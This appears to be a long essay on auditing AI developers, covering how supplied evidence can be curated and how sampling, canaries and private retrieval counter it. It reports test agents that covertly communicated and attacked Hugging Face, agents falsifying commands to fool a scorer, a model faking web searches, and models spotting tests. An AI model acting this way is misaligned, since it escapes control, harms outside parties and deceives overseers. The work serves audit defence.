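Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to measure diesel cars' emissions on real roads, and in 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted using the software only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. The EPA warned all carmakers within days of its 2015 notice that it would also test cars under other conditions, which it declined to specify.

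A more recent case involves Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose public Ad Library lets anyone search for advertisements by keyword. Japanese regulators used it to look for scams. According to a 2025 Reuters report described in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam ads that came up. This let Meta avoid a crackdown without paying to check ads systematically.

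Reuters learned of this from internal company documents and reported that Meta later used the approach in other countries. Meta denied that it was misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from its platforms. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the regulators were using their searches to sample all the ads. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches would turn up 50 of them. Deleting those 50 would remove only 5% of the scam ads, but the regulators would find none. Godinot and colleagues use the case to argue for audits that hide the auditor's queries from the company.

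### Error

Facebook gave academics a dataset on how its users interacted with posts and links, and many of them used it to study misinformation. In September 2021 Craig Timberg of *The Washington Post* reported that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users, those with no detectable political leanings. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the dataset's figures did not match a report on popular content that Facebook had published a month earlier. Facebook apologised, called the omission a technical error and said it would correct the data. No public evidence suggests that the omission was deliberate, but it undermined research that academics had already published.

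An omission like this can badly distort an average. Suppose political news made up 10% of what the included half of users saw and 2% of what the missing half saw. If both halves saw the same amount of content, the true average would be 6%, but the dataset would give 10% no matter how many of the included users a researcher studied.

Another error was that Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed the transcripts described earlier. According to Anthropic, the wider search that corrected this first filtered for simple signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check because missing one would have shown that the method was unreliable. But four incidents make a small test, and all of them came from security evaluations built by the same partner, so the search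 might still miss a different kind of incident.

### Restricted scope

On the website LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Its rules let developers test unreleased models privately before deciding which to publish, which led to a dispute in 2025. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released its Llama 4 models. The public ranking omitted the scores of variants that developers chose not to publish.

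Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 equal variants each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the published variant would gradually remove that advantage. But if the variants differ in quality, testing 27 instead of one also gives a developer a better chance of finding one that voters like.

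LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that a developer who submits fewer models than another is not being treated unfairly. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because outsiders could not test those models. It agreed to change how it selects models for comparison. The rules were public, but a reader of the ranking could not tell how many attempts a developer had made to get a given score.

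A related episode that month was closer to misleading. Meta advertised a high LMArena score that came from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, rather than the version people could download. Meta's announcement did call the tested version experimental. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena also tightened its policy and added the downloadable version to its leaderboard, where it ranked far lower.

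### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents in the test were working on hacking tasks and should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

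OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. This left out earlier message boards, which OpenAI says its agents had used since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had agreed from the start that the researchers could publish the scope and terms, so readers can see these limits.

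Who selected the transcripts mattered just as much, and it took longer to sort out. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers asked how OpenAI had built this dataset and noted in their second draft that it was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, so the first set must have included only around 180 of the 1,196, or 15%.

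The first set was a reasonable starting point for reconstructing the break-in but a poor basis for estimating how many agents joined the attack, because searching for signs of a break-in favours agents that took part in one. With the fuller set, METR estimated that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. On their third visit, the researchers also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a large joint project, was an agent's name.

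METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of that activity. The test worked because the board was a second record of the same events. But OpenAI had supplied both records, and METR could learn little from the test about agents that communicated only elsewhere.

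At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained commands that the agents had falsified while looking for ways to fool an automated scorer. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also relied on one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR caught no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

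OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while the researchers' private report had included more than 100. METR stated that it had noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators, affected its judgement in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the researchers' remit did not include checking it.

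Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the investigation as a sign of how little authority outside auditors have. They note that it was the only external investigation and that the researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. METR nevertheless called the exercise an excellent precedent. That description is fair if the alternative is no outside investigation, and OpenAI supplied more data each time the researchers asked. A month later, METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

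### Examples missing from Anthropic's public report

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* for METR. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the redacted public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

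Anthropic argues in the report that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". The public version also has sections on the scope of the redactions and on important limitations of Anthropic's internal safeguards. Anthropic therefore did not present its monitoring as flawless, and METR's finding is not evidence that Anthropic chose the redactions to make itself look better.

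Even a confidentiality rule adopted in good faith can skew the published examples. A detailed account of how a model got past a monitor could help someone else do the same, so a careful company might withhold it and publish only the cases the monitor caught. This would make the monitor look more reliable than it is. Outside readers could correct for this if the company published how many examples of each kind it had withheld.

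METR had agreed to this review under older terms, and its access improved afterward. In November, it published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which Anthropic gave it the private *Risk Report* and extensive other non-public data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

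According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This time METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

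### No known case from an interpretability audit

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer curating examples for an interpretability audit. Researchers testing interpretability tools have shown that this could work, as Brown and Kvinge did with explanations of image classifiers.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that it has never happened. Outside interpretability audits of leading models are rare, and successful curation would leave nothing unusual in the findings. Suppose there had been ten such audits, developers had curated the examples in half of them, and each instance had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of curation coming to light in any one audit would be 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%, and the chance of hearing nothing about any of the ten would be

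$$(1 - 0.025)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

If no developer had ever curated examples, the chance of hearing nothing would be 1. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that a developer had or had never done this should therefore be only 56% confident that it had never happened.

The record doesn't support suspicion of any particular developer. The cases from other fields show that companies sometimes have the opportunity and motive to shape the evidence, and that serious gaps also arise without bad intent. They can't show how common such behaviour is, because they are known only through exposure or disclosure.

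### Advance knowledge and a second source

The two deliberate cases depended on knowing the test in advance. Volkswagen knew the driving schedule, and Meta knew the search terms. On LMArena, developers could see private results before choosing what to publish. Facebook's error didn't depend on knowing the researchers' questions, so keeping them secret would not have prevented it. Keeping a test secret therefore helps prevent developers from tailoring evidence to it, but doesn't ensure that a dataset they supply is complete.

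People found most of the gaps by comparing the evidence with a second source. In Volkswagen's case, the second source was a set of road measurements, and in Facebook's it was another of the company's own publications. The reviewers of Anthropic's report could compare its internal and public versions. A second source can therefore be useful even when it comes from the audited company, as long as whatever caused the gap in the first source did not also affect the second.

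None of these cases is an exact model for an interpretability audit:

| Case | Main difference from an interpretability audit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The cars behaved differently during the test. A model can behave normally on every example in a curated dataset, because the gap is in the choice of inputs. |
| Meta's ad searches | Regulators could only find ads that Meta had left in place. An auditor with access to a model can write new inputs. |
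| Facebook's dataset | Researchers mostly wanted averages over many users, which a small omission would barely change. It could completely hide a rare mechanism. |
| LMArena | Developers chose between versions of a model, whereas curation changes the inputs to one version. |
| Hugging Face attack | Investigators knew that an attack had happened and roughly what to look for. An auditor may not know that a mechanism exists. |
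| Anthropic's public report | Readers had only written evidence. An auditor with white-box access can run tests. |

White-box access also makes some kinds of deception easier to catch. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the models' internal activity was decisive in detecting the swaps, and the layers nearest the input helped most. Such access would not reveal that a developer had curated the probe dataset, because the model's responses to the chosen examples would be genuine.

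## Obtaining examples the developer did not choose

The most direct protection against a curated probe dataset is to get inputs from another source. An auditor can take them from public datasets, write new ones, or draw them at random from the developer's records of how people use the model. Random draws represent real use best, but they depend on records that the developer keeps.

### Public data

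In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well public data can substitute for private records. They took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates they saw after the model's release. They did this with recent ChatGPT conversations and with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT.

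Estimates from the private records were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations by a factor of 2.44. If the true rate of some misbehaviour were 10 in 100,000, a typical WildChat estimate would be about 24 or about 4 in 100,000, which is accurate enough to tell common problems from uncommon ones.

WildChat is less suitable for finding a rare mechanism in a current model. It contains people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is unlikely to include the trigger for a mechanism that acts only when an AI agent has free access to a company's servers. Williams and colleagues say someone would need to test separately whether public data work for agents. Developers can also download any public dataset and test their model on it before an audit begins.

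### The auditor's own prompts

An auditor who writes the inputs can target a specific concern and keep the inputs secret. But the auditor has to think of the right inputs, and models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models assigned a 13% to 27% higher probability to being tested when prompts were written the way AI researchers write.

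OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. It could also affect an interpretability audit, because a harmful mechanism might stay inactive on prompts that look like tests.

An auditor can test whether the model can tell the prompts from real conversations by mixing the two and asking the model to sort them, then rewrite the prompts it identifies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a similar comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, which used records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the real examples. Passing the test is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may detect differences internally that it doesn't report when asked.

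### Random draws from deployment records

Using real conversations largely avoids this problem, and nobody has to guess in advance which ones matter. But a random sample can only include conversations from the list it is drawn from. For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface (API) and the coding agent Codex.

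The reasons were privacy and technical limits, and the paper states the exclusions openly. They would still matter a great deal to an auditor. If a mechanism acts only when the model edits a company's code, its trigger might never appear in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, however large. (The researchers studied Codex separately, using about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI's own employees.)

The model also has to run under realistic conditions. The study's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to the choice of conversations. An interpretability auditor could likewise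 miss a mechanism by running the right inputs without the model's usual tools and system instructions.

At present the developer is usually the only party that can vouch that the records are complete. An auditor can check their completeness against a second record, as METR did with the message board in the Hugging Face investigation, or compare the number of conversations with billing totals for the same period. The auditor can also plant conversations by using the product as an ordinary customer for some weeks, then request the records and look for those conversations. If the auditor plants 20 conversations and finds them all, they can be 95% confident that the records include at least 86% of conversations like them, because with a smaller share the chance of finding all 20 would be below $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%.

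This proves something only about conversations like the planted ones. If the developer removed conversations about one subject, only planted conversations about that subject would reveal it. A cryptographic commitment to the records can prove that nobody altered them later, but not that they were complete to begin with.

### How many random inputs an auditor needs

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the inputs in the records trigger a mechanism. A single random input misses the trigger with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent inputs all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one trigger, the auditor needs that probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

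$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Share of inputs that trigger the mechanism | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If a mechanism is active on a fraction $q$ of inputs, an auditor needs about $3/q$ random examples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the general form for random testing. An auditor needs on the order of $(1/\epsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ queries to detect a property present in more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, with a probability $\delta$ of missing it.

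An auditor can also use the formula to limit how common triggers could be when a search finds none. An auditor who examines 1.3 million random conversations and finds no trigger can say with 95% confidence that triggers are rarer than about 1 in 430,000. But a trigger that turned up once in a million requests would still occur 1,000 times a day in a model that handled a billion requests daily.

All this assumes that the auditor recognises a trigger when it comes up. Ordinary circuit discovery would not help with that, because one trigger among 29,956 inputs is only 0.003% of them, and in the earlier table even the strongest connection was not included in the circuit until triggers made up 1% of the inputs.

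The auditor therefore has to search a large random sample by screening each input separately, for instance for unusual internal activity, and setting aside the odd ones. The auditor then derives the circuit from a smaller dataset with a much larger share of relevant inputs. If 1 in 10,000 inputs is a trigger, collecting 24 triggers by random draws alone would take about 240,000 inputs on average. Once the auditor has found one trigger, writing variations on it is much less work.

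Estimating how often something happens takes more data than finding one case, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also makes this distinction. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) says that an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 requires around a million samples. By the formula above, about 300,000 would be enough to see it once. A million would contain ten cases on average, enough to estimate the probability with a standard error of about a third of its value. That paper is about sampling many responses to one prompt, but the same arithmetic applies to inputs.

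### Sampling some groups more heavily

Stratified sampling can greatly reduce these numbers. The auditor divides the records into groups and takes more inputs from the groups that seem most likely to contain a trigger.

An auditor might have 10 million records, of which 100,000 show the model working with administrator passwords. If 1,000 records contain a trigger and all of them are in that group, the trigger rate is 1 in 10,000 overall but 1 in 100 within the group. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one trigger, the auditor needs 299 random records from the group, compared with 29,956 from the whole set. If only half the triggers are in the group, the auditor needs 598 records from it.

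To estimate the overall rate, the auditor has to undo the deliberate imbalance by weighting each group's rate $\hat q_h$ by its share $W_h$ of all the records:

$$\hat q = \sum_h W_h\,\hat q_h$$

Suppose the auditor draws 300 inputs from the password group and finds three triggers, then draws 300 from the other records and finds none. The weighted estimate is 0.01 (the password group's share of the records) × 0.01 (its trigger rate), or 1 in 10,000. The unweighted figure, 3 in 600, would be fifty times too high.

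If all the triggers are outside the password group, the extra inputs drawn from that group are wasted. It therefore makes sense to draw some inputs from suspicious groups and the rest at random from the full set. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of their method could use stratified sampling to estimate very rare failures, but they did not test this.

Another approach is to extrapolate from a small set of prompts. A model may give a bad answer to a seemingly harmless prompt once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each prompt in the set, then fit a line to the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest value among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

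An auditor could use this method to predict that a problem is likely to appear at a scale nobody has tested. But the method assumes that the small set and the large one come from the same source, so any gap in the records carries over into its predictions. It also requires the probabilities to rise gradually towards the worst case. A mechanism that does nothing until the input contains one exact phrase would produce no upward trend to extrapolate.

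Random sampling can find mechanisms that ordinary use triggers reasonably often, and put a limit on how often it triggers any others. Stratified sampling extends this to rarer triggers if the auditor has a good idea where to look. Neither can find a trigger that is not in the records, such as a future date or an unreleased tool.

### Audits that survive a change of model

Independent inputs are also much less useful if the company can prepare for them or change its answers. Researchers have studied this mostly in fairness audits, where the auditor sends cases to a company's model and sees only its decisions. Auditors often measure the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

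Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, considered a company that changes its model after the audit but keeps the answers the auditor has already seen. They define an audit as manipulation-proof if its estimate would remain accurate whichever model the company switched to:

$$\max_{h\,\in\,\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)} \left|\mu(h)-\hat\mu\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $h^*$ is the audited model, $S$ is the set of inputs the auditor used, and $\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)$ contains every model of the declared type that gives the same answers as $h^*$ on those inputs. The true gap of a model $h$ is $\mu(h)$, the auditor's estimate is $\hat\mu$, and $\epsilon$ is the error the auditor will accept.

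A random sample can be accurate without meeting this standard. Suppose a group has 800 people and the auditor checks the decisions on 400 of them at random. The auditor's estimate of the group's approval rate will probably be close to the true rate at the time of the audit. But the company can still decide the other 400 cases differently, which could move that rate by as much as 50 percentage points.

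Knowing what type of model the company uses can help if the model is very simple, since a few answers then reveal a lot about the rest. It does not help with flexible models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the queries protects the auditor better than random sampling with the right mix of groups. On three datasets, they also found that the most accurate model settings were mostly easy to audit, so an honest company would not often create the problem by accident. But a company could create it on purpose with little loss, because the settings hardest to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The researchers argue that regulators need more than black-box access.

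Bigger audits help, but slowly. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could always widen the gap afterwards, even if the auditor chose the best possible cases to check. Let $N$ be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, $B$ the number the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. The company can widen the gap by at least

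$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

If there are two groups of 500 people and half of each group is approved, $N$ is 500. The gap could still be as large as 80 points if an auditor checks 100 cases, and 40 points if the auditor checks 300. These are worst-case figures because they assume the company can give any answer it likes on every case the auditor did not check.

### What the auditor knows privately

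A company could also give an auditor different answers than it gives its customers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) asked whether an auditor could catch this by knowing roughly what honest answers look like. They call this knowledge the auditor's prior.

The researchers first show that a public prior offers no protection, because a company that knows which sets of answers the auditor would find believable can always choose one that also looks fair. They therefore propose a private collection of cases with known correct answers. The auditor compares the company's answers with the correct ones and becomes suspicious if the error rate is higher than a good model's should be.

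This works well only when the task is easy. In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, depending on how strict the auditor was. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the amount a company could hide fell to zero for the task of telling whether a person in a photograph was smiling, but not for the other tasks. Good models make few mistakes about smiles, so false answers stand out, but on a hard task even an honest company's model makes many mistakes, and a dishonest company's false answers can pass for ordinary errors.

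### Hiding the audit inside a larger set

In the 2026 paper that discusses Meta's deleted scam advertisements, Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol called R2esPIR to hide an auditor's queries.

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set of cases. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The company runs its model on every case in the set and commits to the answers by sending the auditor a digest, a kind of fingerprint of the whole table. If the company changed an answer afterwards, the table would no longer match the digest.
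3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of the cases and fetches only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor includes some canaries, which are cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows from another source, such as the company's public service. A false answer to any of them exposes the company.
5. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample and decides whether the company passes.

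With private information retrieval, the company looks up an answer without learning which one, because it computes on every answer in the table. Suppose the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 in encrypted form. The encryption scheme lets the company multiply each answer by the matching encrypted number and add up the results without decrypting anything. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, fetching one answer from a one-gibibyte table took about an eighth of a second.

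The chance that the canaries expose a company that has falsified $m$ of $n$ answers is

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where $k$ is the number of canaries and $q$ now stands for the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. For a hidden sample, $n$ becomes $N$, the size of the whole candidate set.

The researchers calculated this probability for a company trying to hide half of its gap, with $q$ at 0.8 and up to 50 canaries. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which defendants will reoffend, with race as the protected attribute, 50 canaries would expose the company 67.89% of the time in an ordinary audit and 89.96% of the time under R2esPIR. On HateDay, a set of Twitter posts for detecting hate speech, the figures were 1.52% and 2.81%. The gap there was tiny and one group was small, so the company had to falsify 26 of 36,450 answers even under the new protocol. Raising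 the chance of exposure to 95% would take more than 5,000 canaries, because rare falsifications are as hard to find by sampling as rare triggers.

### Where the improvement comes from

These comparisons make hiding the sample look more powerful than it is. To pass an ordinary audit, where it knows the cases, the company must falsify at least

$$(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers. Here $d$ is the true gap, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the sample. This number is necessary, because with fewer falsifications the company would fail. The corresponding theorem for R2esPIR gives

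$$\left(|d|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. This number is sufficient to pass with probability at least $1-\delta$. It does not show that the company must falsify so many, and a company willing to take a risk could falsify fewer.

The square root is a safety margin. The company does not know which cases the auditor will draw, so it falsifies more answers than it needs to in case the draw is unlucky. Suppose an audit covers 400 people in two equal groups, and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the limit. In an ordinary audit, the company must falsify 2 of the 400 answers, or 0.5%. With a candidate set of 2,000 and no safety margin, it would falsify about 10, which is also 0.5%, so the canaries would be just as likely to expose it.

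With the margin needed for a 95% chance of passing, the number rises to 220 of 2,000, or 11%. Five canaries would then expose the company about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit. But a margin that large is possible only if the rules allow a gap of at least 21 points. Under a stricter limit, the company can do no more than remove the gap.

That is what happened in the published results. Godinot and colleagues say that in some of their settings the company could not reach the safety margin, and that they then counted the falsifications needed to bring the gap to zero. Their figures imply that this was so in all seven settings. For COMPAS and race, the calculation comes apart like this:

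| Audit | False answers | Share | Exposed by 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39 of 1,389 | 2.8% | 68% |
| Hidden sample, no safety margin | 78 of 2,778 | 2.8% | 68% |
| Hidden sample, whole gap removed | 156 of 2,778 | 5.6% | 90% |

The candidate set was twice as large as the sample, which doubled the number of false answers without changing their share. That number doubled again under the assumption that the company removes its whole gap instead of half. The entire improvement in detection, from 68% to 90%, therefore depends on how cautious the company is.

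Hiding the sample still helps somewhat if the company is not cautious. A company that falsified only the minimum would have a gap right at the limit across the candidate set, so it would fail about half the time by chance, whereas in an ordinary audit it could be certain of passing. The protocol therefore makes a dishonest company choose between falsifying more, which raises its risk of exposure, and accepting a higher risk of failing.

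### What carries over to interpretability audits

In these studies, the auditor depends on the company for every answer. An interpretability auditor with a copy of the weights runs the model and computes its answers and internal activity directly. The company cannot falsify these results, so the auditor does not need private retrieval, or canaries to catch false answers. A later change of model is also easier to detect, since a cryptographic commitment to the weights would show whether the released model is the one the auditor examined.

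Some auditors will see the model's internal activity only through the developer's software, on the developer's computers. They still rely on the developer to report that activity truthfully. Canaries could help if the auditor has a trustworthy way of knowing the correct results.

Once an auditor has the weights, the main remaining risk is that the developer knew the probe dataset in advance. Godinot and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a company with a sufficiently flexible model does not need to lie to an auditor, because it can train the model to give the expected answers on the audit's inputs. A developer could likewise adjust the model to the probe dataset before handing over the weights, and the auditor's measurements of that model would still be genuine.

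The developer should therefore hand over the weights, or commit to them, before the auditor chooses the inputs. If the developer learns the inputs after that, it does little harm unless the auditor wants to reuse them on the next model.

A secret draw from a shared candidate set gives weaker protection, because the developer can prepare for the whole set. Preparing becomes harder as the set grows and comes to resemble everything people do with the model. It may be quite feasible for a few thousand public prompts, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' result on public priors is a good reason not to rely on such prompts. A secret draw also can't test triggers that are missing from the set, which is a particular concern if the developer helped to assemble it.

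## Checking examples that the developer supplied

Some inputs exist only inside the company that built the model, such as the prompts behind past incidents, records of AI agents working on the company's servers, and exercises written for tools that nobody outside has seen. An auditor has to get these from the developer and then work out whether they are a fair selection.

### Comparison with a trusted sample

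The auditor can compare the supplied examples with a trusted sample, which is a set of examples whose origin the auditor controls or can verify. A two-sample test measures how much the two sets differ and how often a difference at least that large would occur by chance if both were drawn at random from the same source.

A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It needs one number for each example, such as the length of the text or the activity of one neuron, and it finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two sets:

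$$D = \max_x \left|F_T(x)-F_S(x)\right|$$

Here $F_T(x)$ is the share of trusted examples with a value of at most $x$, and $F_S(x)$ is the same share for the supplied examples. With $n_T$ trusted and $n_S$ supplied examples, chance produces a gap larger than the following only about 5% of the time:

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n_T+n_S}{n_T\,n_S}}$$

Suppose a developer supplies 600 records of agents at work and describes them as a random draw from its internal logs. During a short site visit, the auditor draws 200 records at random from the same logs. For samples of these sizes, the threshold is 0.11. If 45% of the auditor's records have at most 100 steps, compared with 60% of the developer's, the gap is at least 0.15, so the 600 records are probably not a random draw. The cause may be innocent, such as software that discards long records, but the auditor can now ask why the developer's sample contains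 more short records.

The trusted sample has to come from the same source as the developer's examples, or the test will find differences that aren't evidence of biased selection. For example, agent records from inside a company will look different from public chat conversations even if the developer chose the records fairly.

### Why a passed test does not show that the set is complete

Suppose a share $p$ of the logs consists of some particular kind of record, and the developer leaves all of it out. Let $G$ be the cumulative curve of the remaining records and $H$ the curve of the missing ones. The full logs then have the curve $F = (1-p)G + pH$, so

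$$\left|F-G\right| = p\left|H-G\right| \le p$$

The omission can therefore never create a true gap larger than $p$. If 2% of the logs are missing, the gap is at most 2 percentage points, far below the example's threshold of 11. To lower the threshold to 2 points, the auditor would need about 9,200 records in each set. If the missing kind of record makes up 1 in 10,000, each set would need about 370 million records. Both figures assume the best case, in which the auditor happens to measure something that perfectly separates the missing records from the rest.

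The auditor does much better by counting a category chosen in advance. Suppose four of the 200 trusted records involve administrator passwords and none of the 600 supplied ones do. If all 800 records came from the same source, the chance that all four would be among the trusted records is about 0.4%. But an auditor who checks 100 categories should expect a few odd results by luck, and the usual correction is to require a result 100 times less likely than for a single category. The auditor would then need six password records against none, instead of four. It is therefore best to write down a short list of categories before looking at the data.

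*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairness audit that uses SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each feature, such as age or income, contributed to a model's decisions. SHAP compares those decisions with reference data, and the company supplies a sample of that data. The auditor already has the model's outputs for the whole dataset, so they can test whether the sample looks like a random draw, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the distribution of the outputs and a Wald test for their average. The researchers found that a company could pass both tests and still mislead SHAP by biasing the sample.

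In that setting, the survey *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) points out, the company alone holds the data and hands out samples from it. An auditor can choose the sample without taking the data away. The developer numbers all its records and commits to the list, and the auditor then picks numbers at random. This makes the sample random, but the auditor still can't be sure that the list is complete.

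### Grouping examples by what the model does with them

Two prompts can look alike and set off different computations, so an auditor should also compare examples by their effect inside the model. Rai and colleagues offer a way to do this. Their method, DCD-Cluster, adds a step before circuit discovery:

1. Score every connection on each example separately, with EAP-IG or a similar method.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of top-scoring connections that holds 99% of the total score. This turns the scores into a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each connection.
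3. Compress each list, which has tens of thousands to about a million entries, into 20 numbers that preserve most of the differences between examples.
4. Sort the examples into groups with similar numbers. A statistical rule chooses how many groups to make by comparing how tight they are with what random data would give.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group, which gives one circuit per group instead of one for the whole dataset.

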